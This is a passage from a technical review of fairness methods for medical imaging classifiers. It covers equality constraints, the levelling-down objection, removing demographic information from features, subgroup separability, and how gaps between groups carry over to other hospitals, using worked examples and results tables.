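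Suppose ordinary training gives errors of $e_{maj}$ for the majority and $e_{min}$ for the minority, with $e_{min}$ the higher of the two. A model with an equality constraint has an error of $r$ for both. If the majority makes up a share $p$ of the target population, equality lowers the average error when

$$r < p\,e_{maj} + (1-p)\,e_{min}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p < \frac{e_{min}-r}{e_{min}-e_{maj}}$$

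For example, suppose ordinary training gives errors of 0.10 for the majority group and 0.20 for the other group, and equality gives 0.16 for both. The limit is then (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.20 − 0.10) = 0.4, so equality lowers the average error only where the majority group's share is below 40%. The average falls from 0.17 to 0.16 at a hospital where that share is 30%, but rises from 0.15 to 0.16 at one where it is 50%.

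If the error under equality is 0.21, the limit is −0.1, so equality doesn't lower the average error for any mix of patients, because it raises the error in both groups. The penalty sweep resembles this case, but the errors are inputs to the theorem, so it doesn't explain why a constraint would raise the minority's error to 0.21.

A model that knows each patient's group can satisfy the constraint without harming the minority. It could keep its decisions for the minority and add mistakes for the majority until both errors were 0.20, though this would help neither group. An error of 0.21 for both groups therefore means that the model couldn't treat the groups separately or that training failed to find a better solution.

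#### Recovering the best model

Maity and colleagues also show that an equality constraint can fully correct for a biased mix of training data if the best model for the target population already has equal errors across groups. If every group has the same error $r$, the average error is $r$ whatever the mix of groups. Minimising the average error on the biased data under the constraint therefore minimises it in the target population too, and training recovers the best model. This argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

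Equalised odds also needs the overall disease prevalence in the training data to match that of the target population. Even when all groups have the same rate of missed cases and the same false positive rate, the average error still depends on that prevalence. If the prevalence matches, recovery is guaranteed even when the training data has too few patients from one group. Without that match, equality can make things worse even if the best model is fair.

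To see how, suppose that 10% of training patients and 50% of target patients have the disease. Groups A and B are equally large and have the same prevalence, and only three models are available:

| Model | Missed cases, A and B | False positives, A and B | Training error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0.200 | **0.200** |
| 2 | 90%, 90% | 2%, 2% | 0.108 | 0.460 |
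| 3 | 60%, 80% | 3%, 2% | **0.093** | 0.363 |

Model 1 performs best in the target population and satisfies equalised odds. Ordinary training selects model 3. Training under an equalised-odds constraint selects model 2, which has a lower training error than model 1 but performs much worse than model 3 in the target population.

Equality can help when the conditions hold. In simulations with a fixed prevalence, Maity and colleagues found that a model trained for equalised odds kept almost the same accuracy on balanced test data however rare one group was in training. They also predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with groups defined by race and sex. Training for equalised odds raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2% on data with equal numbers from each group, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on data with the original mix, which is what a random test split would contain.

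In medical imaging, the assumption that the best model has equal errors across groups is often doubtful because one group's images can be harder to interpret. Prevalence can also differ between the hospital that provided the training data and the one that uses the model. Enforcing equality is most promising when researchers have good evidence that the gap comes from a biased sample.

### The levelling-down objection

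The theory treats equality as a way to improve performance, but some people value it for its own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss an objection to this view that philosophers have debated for decades. If equality is all that matters, making better-off people as badly off as everyone else is an improvement, even if nobody benefits.

They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients. Developers might first raise sensitivity for Black patients by accepting more false alarms, until any further increase would cause too many. They could still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers in white patients, but this would do nothing for Black patients' diagnoses. The objection is that a change that benefits no one can't be an improvement.

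Most egalitarians avoid the levelling-down objection by valuing welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down makes a situation better in one respect but worse overall. Equality can also have indirect benefits, such as preventing stigma and helping people live together as equals. When a resource is scarce, removing one group's unfair advantage can give others a better chance of receiving it.

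Accepting a loss can also pressure people to change an unfair system. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for an advantaged group to delay its use until it works well enough for everyone. But they think such reasons rarely justify levelling down in machine learning, and that researchers seldom consider them when enforcing equality. Accurate diagnosis is also not a scarce good that groups compete for.

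Levelling down can even reinforce inequality. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Everyone then had the same access, but the closure still expressed contempt for Black residents. Similarly, equal error rates don't show whether a model's developers gave every group equal concern.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for each group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%. Lowering a better group's sensitivity doesn't help meet such a standard, so the standard creates no direct incentive to level down. However, reaching a given level of equality this way usually lowers overall accuracy more than an ordinary equality constraint does. A model can also meet a minimum sensitivity simply by calling every patient positive, so a useful standard has to limit false alarms too.

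## Does removing group information from a model's features help?

Equality constraints act on a network's scores, while adversarial and disentangling methods try to remove information about the patient's group from the features used to compute those scores. Jones and colleagues prove that when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that ERM would have used also removes some information that helps predict the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that these methods reduced differences in error rates with little loss in performance. The two results are compatible because the proof is about keeping all the predictive information, while the experiments tested whether error rates became more equal.

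### Disease features and group features

Jones and colleagues divide the content of an image into *disease features*, caused by the patient's condition, and *group features*, caused by the patient's group. In a skin photograph, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. The label records the condition, sometimes wrongly.

They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease features. Three mechanisms can make it biased:

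- **Presentation:** The disease looks different in different groups. If doctors tend to diagnose one group later, for example, its X-rays will show more advanced disease.
- **Prevalence:** The disease is more common in one group. A chest X-ray dataset might contain more men with the disease than women because of physiology or unequal access to care.
- **Annotation:** The same condition gets different labels in different groups, perhaps because the groups attend hospitals with different diagnostic practices.

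Here, "biased" is a technical term that includes real medical differences. Jones and colleagues assume the differences are spurious, but they say that an expert has to judge this in each case and that a model should use real differences.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumothorax and 10% of patients without it. A dataset has equal numbers of men and women. Half of the men and a tenth of the women have pneumothorax. The X-ray also reveals the patient's sex. The table compares a network that uses both the shadow and the patient's sex with one that uses only the shadow. Doctors act on scores above 60%.

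| | Shadow and sex | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|
| Score with shadow (women, men) | 50%, 90% | 79%, 79% |
| Sensitivity (women, men) | 0%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| False positive rate (women, men) | 0%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| AUROC within each sex | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for all patients | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Ignoring the patient's sex gives men and women the same error rates but lowers the overall AUROC. It also makes the scores inaccurate, since a woman with the shadow gets a score of 79% when her risk is 50%.

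### Why the two aims conflict

The proof by Jones and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Features that are independent of the group can't use the group features, so they can use at most the disease features.
2. Assume that ERM learns exactly the features it needs to predict the label. It then uses group features only if they add something to the disease features, which means that the training data are biased.
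3. Removal is *effective* if it takes away group information that ERM would have used. By step 2, this requires biased training data.
4. Removal is *harmless* if the remaining features contain as much information about the label in the test data as the whole image does. This requires unbiased test data.
5. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once.

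Step 4 uses *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$, disease features $X_Z$ and group features $X_A$,

$$I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$$

The last term is what the group features add. A network without them can match one that uses the full image only if this term is zero in the test data.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower limit on error when prevalence differs between groups. If the features are independent of the group, every group gets the same share of positive calls, $q$. A group with prevalence $\pi$ then has an error of at least $|q-\pi|$, so the errors of two groups add up to at least the difference between their prevalences.

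In the example, if the features are fully independent of sex, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 40%. Calling every patient with the shadow positive gives an error rate of only 10% in each group, but the shadow appears in 50% of men and 18% of women, so it carries some information about sex. A method that enforces full independence therefore has to remove some of the information about the shadow too. For pneumothorax in White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, the minimum combined error is only about 2 percentage points, because the disease is rare in both groups.

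Requiring independence only among patients with the same label avoids this problem, because the network can then use the shadow freely. This requirement gives equalised odds.

### Which assumptions matter?

In real images, the same feature can reflect both disease severity and group, as when one group tends to have more advanced disease. Parikh and colleagues point out that matching the groups' features may then give a mild case in one group the same features as a severe case in the other.

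The conclusion holds even without a clean division, however. If a set of features keeps all the information about the label, it determines each patient's true risk. If those features are also independent of the group, the risk is too, so an ERM network that kept only the risk would contain no group information to remove.

Step 2 is more doubtful, because real networks keep information that their task doesn't require. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments on CheXpert, a second classifier could recover a patient's sex from an ordinary network's features with an AUROC of 0.98. Removal methods lowered that AUROC to 0.60–0.64, while the AUROC for the diagnosis fell by 0.01. Much of the information about sex was therefore unnecessary for the diagnosis.

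Information that a model doesn't need does no harm with unlimited data, because the model can learn to ignore it. But a network trained on limited data may rely on a group feature that happens to match the label in the training images. Jones and colleagues accept that removing group information could help in that case by narrowing the range of models that training can produce, but they doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

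Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. They study linear classifiers whose weights have a length of at most $A$. Let $C$ be the largest size of an image's features along the direction that separates the two groups' averages, and $B$ the largest size in all other directions. With $n$ training images, they compare upper limits on how well the classifier could fit random labels:

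$$\frac{A\sqrt{B^2+C^2}}{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{ without the constraint}, \qquad \frac{AB}{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{ with it}$$

Reducing the upper limit leaves less room for overfitting. If $B$ and $C$ are equal, the constraint reduces the limit as much as doubling the data would. This argument holds only if the group and the label are unrelated in the training data, or if weights are used to make them unrelated. The actual gain could be much smaller, because the argument compares upper limits.

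They also trained networks to recognise pneumonia in CheXpert images selected so that 90% of the women but only 10% of the men had it. One method weighted the images to remove this link between sex and pneumonia. Another did the same and added a penalty on differences between men's and women's features.

| Method | AUROC, same link in test data | AUROC, no link in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
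| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Adding the penalty to weighting raised AUROC by 0.06 when the link between sex and pneumonia was gone, but did not raise it on the same-distribution test. The ordinary networks are a poor baseline because their AUROC in the linked data was only 0.71. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would reach about 0.86 there, given that nearly a third of the patients had pneumonia.

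The better evidence that the penalty can help when data is limited comes from bird photographs. The penalty improved AUROC on a same-distribution test even when the birds and backgrounds were unrelated in training. This experiment didn't show a gain for X-rays.

### Subgroup separability

How much a network can use group information depends on how much of it the images contain. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured this by training networks to predict the group instead of the disease. They call the AUROC of these predictions on test images *subgroup separability*. It describes the images rather than one diagnostic network, unlike the distances between groups that Alloula and colleagues measured in pretrained features.

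| Images and attribute | Separability |
|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina), sex | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | 0.723 |
| HAM10000, age | 0.803 |
| PAPILA, age | 0.812 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | 0.891 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.920 and 0.930 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.936 and 0.951 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.980 and 0.986 |

How separable the groups are in the images determines which groups are harmed by biased labels. As in Martinez and colleagues' formula, a network's score for an image is an average of the groups' label rates, weighted by how likely the image is to come from each group.

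Suppose two groups are the same size and an image indicates a 60% risk of disease in both, but some sick patients in group B are labeled negative. The table shows the score the network learns.

| Share of group B's positives with wrong labels | Recognisable groups: A | Recognisable groups: B | Unrecognisable groups: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |

With a threshold of 50%, a network that can recognise the groups misses these cases only in group B. If it can't recognise them, the correct labels in group A lead it to detect the cases in both groups in the first row, but the wrong labels in group B lead it to miss them in both groups in the second. Researchers who looked only at the gap between groups would see no problem in the second row. The table also shows that removing group information can spread the effect of annotation bias over both groups,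 but doesn't correct the wrong labels.

The 2023 study tested this by giving negative labels to 25% of the positive patients in one group, training ten networks on each version of the data, and testing on the original labels. None of the five combinations with a separability below 0.9 showed a significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the higher the separability, the more accuracy fell in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

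### Experiments with planted bias

For the later paper, Jones and colleagues used the same five datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. For each combination, they kept the original data, which they treated as unbiased, and made three biased versions, one for each kind of bias. To create the bias, they took half of the positive patients in one group and either blurred their images slightly, removed them from the data, or labelled them negative. They trained ERM and two adversarial methods on every version with five random seeds, for 660 runs in total. One adversary was trained to predict the group across all patients, and the other to predict it among patients with the same label.

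When both the training and test data came from the original version, removing group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. The losses were largest where separability was low, possibly because faint group information is more entangled with the signs of disease. Accuracy didn't rise even in PAPILA, the smallest dataset, where a benefit from limited data would be most likely.

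With biased training data and unbiased test data, removing group information raised accuracy for the affected group mainly when the bias was in presentation and separability was high. Only one group had blurred images, so blur revealed the group, and removing group information probably helped by discouraging the network from using blur. Removal gave little benefit for bias in prevalence or annotation. Where separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

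Across all three kinds of bias, the gain from removal rose significantly with separability. But all six combinations with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below are skin or retinal images from much smaller datasets, so the pattern could be due to dataset size or image type instead. The 2023 study has the same problem. The researchers also gave each adversary the same strength on every dataset, which may have been too strong for the smaller ones. A clearer test would use a single dataset and vary the share of images with an added mark that reveals the group.

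### Smaller gaps at the training hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR using six methods: ERM, resampling, group DRO, two adversarial methods and parameter averaging. They compared underdiagnosis between groups, measured as the false positive rate for "No Finding" and the share of missed cases for three diseases.

Networks whose features contained more group information tended to have larger gaps between groups. For "No Finding", the correlation between age information and the age gap was 0.82 across networks. With ERM, the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial training and group DRO could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar, both overall and in the worst group.

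This doesn't contradict the theorem. In the example with the shadow, removing the patient's sex also closes the gap in sensitivity and leaves the AUROC within each sex unchanged, but it makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. Yang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for "No Finding", where networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age). The networks with smaller gaps in error rates also had lower F1 scores and showed no clear gain in performance for each group.

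More recent studies show similar trade-offs. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to detect pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in CheXpert after excluding half of the women who had it. They compared ERM with the two ways of removing group information.

| | ERM | Independent of sex overall | Independent of sex within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
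| Gap in the share of positive calls that are correct | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Making features fully independent of sex should conflict with equalised odds when prevalence differs between the sexes. Methods that aim for this independence made the equalised-odds gap much larger on some of the study's non-medical datasets but halved it on X-rays, perhaps because they removed only part of the information about sex. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), separating disease features from group features reduced the gap from 15.4% to 10.9%, while AUROC fell from 83.8% to 83.4%.

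Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, altered the features of frozen foundation models so that a linear classifier could no longer predict age, sex or race from them. With BiomedCLIP's features, the rate of false "No Finding" results was initially 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO's features, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover sex almost perfectly. For patients aged 80 or over, the false "No Finding" rate with BiomedCLIP went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

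As with the race gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, a different threshold for each group might close all of these gaps without changing the features.

### Do smaller gaps carry over to other hospitals?

A hospital that buys a model needs it to work well for its own patients. Yang and colleagues tested their networks trained on MIMIC-CXR on five other chest X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but the gaps between groups were much less predictable. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between a network's gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with groups defined by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis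 and attribute and weakly positive in 3 more.

In an earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), they split the gap at a new hospital into parts:

$$\text{gap}_{new} = \text{gap}_{training} + \text{change}_{group\,1} - \text{change}_{group\,2}$$

Each change is a group's error rate at the new hospital minus its rate at the training hospital. For example, an ERM network trained on CheXpert had almost the same false positive rate for "No Finding" in women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. A method that only equalises error rates at the training hospital does not control these changes.

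Parikh and colleagues prove that if features are independent of the group among patients with the same label, they stay so when only the groups' disease prevalences change between hospitals. Features that are independent of the group overall generally lose that independence. In a test on tabular data, widening the difference in prevalence raised the gap in positive calls from 0.02 to 0.19 for networks whose features were independent of the group overall. The equalised-odds gap stayed small for networks whose features were independent of the group within each label. But the proof assumes that patients with the same label and group produce the same kinds of images at both hospitals, which would not hold if the scanners or stages of disease differed.

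Yang and colleagues did find that removing group information helped somewhat at other hospitals. Among networks with a good overall AUROC, those with the least group information in their features had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR. Of the six methods, adversarial training that ignores the label had the smallest average gap. We would expect these results if some group features act as shortcuts that work only at the training hospital. The results also resemble Maity and colleagues' finding that an equality constraint can help when the population changes.

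The size of this benefit is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, but the p-value for adversarial training against ERM is about 10⁻¹¹⁷. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a value that small. The test seems to have treated 1,000 bootstrap averages as separate observations, and drawing more of them would shrink the p-value without adding evidence. Many of the 42 combinations also share patients, so their results aren't independent.

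A smaller gap between groups on images from another source doesn't mean better diagnosis on those images, either. In Zong and colleagues' benchmark, no removal method significantly outperformed ERM on images from another source. The 2026 studies don't settle whether removal can improve diagnosis in that setting, because Askari and Golnari tested erasure only within CheXpert, and Parikh and colleagues trained and tested their X-ray networks on the same collection.

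A direct test would be to train networks with ERM and with both kinds of removal at one hospital, give ERM a separate threshold for each group, and then evaluate all the networks at several other hospitals without further adjustment. If removal still gave smaller gaps than ERM with separate thresholds, and no group had a higher loss, removal would have been worthwhile. Repeating the training with a tenth of the images would show whether the gain came from limited data or from removing a shortcut. A gain from limited data should shrink as the dataset grows, but a gain from removing a shortcut should remain, because more images from the same hospital contain the same shortcut.
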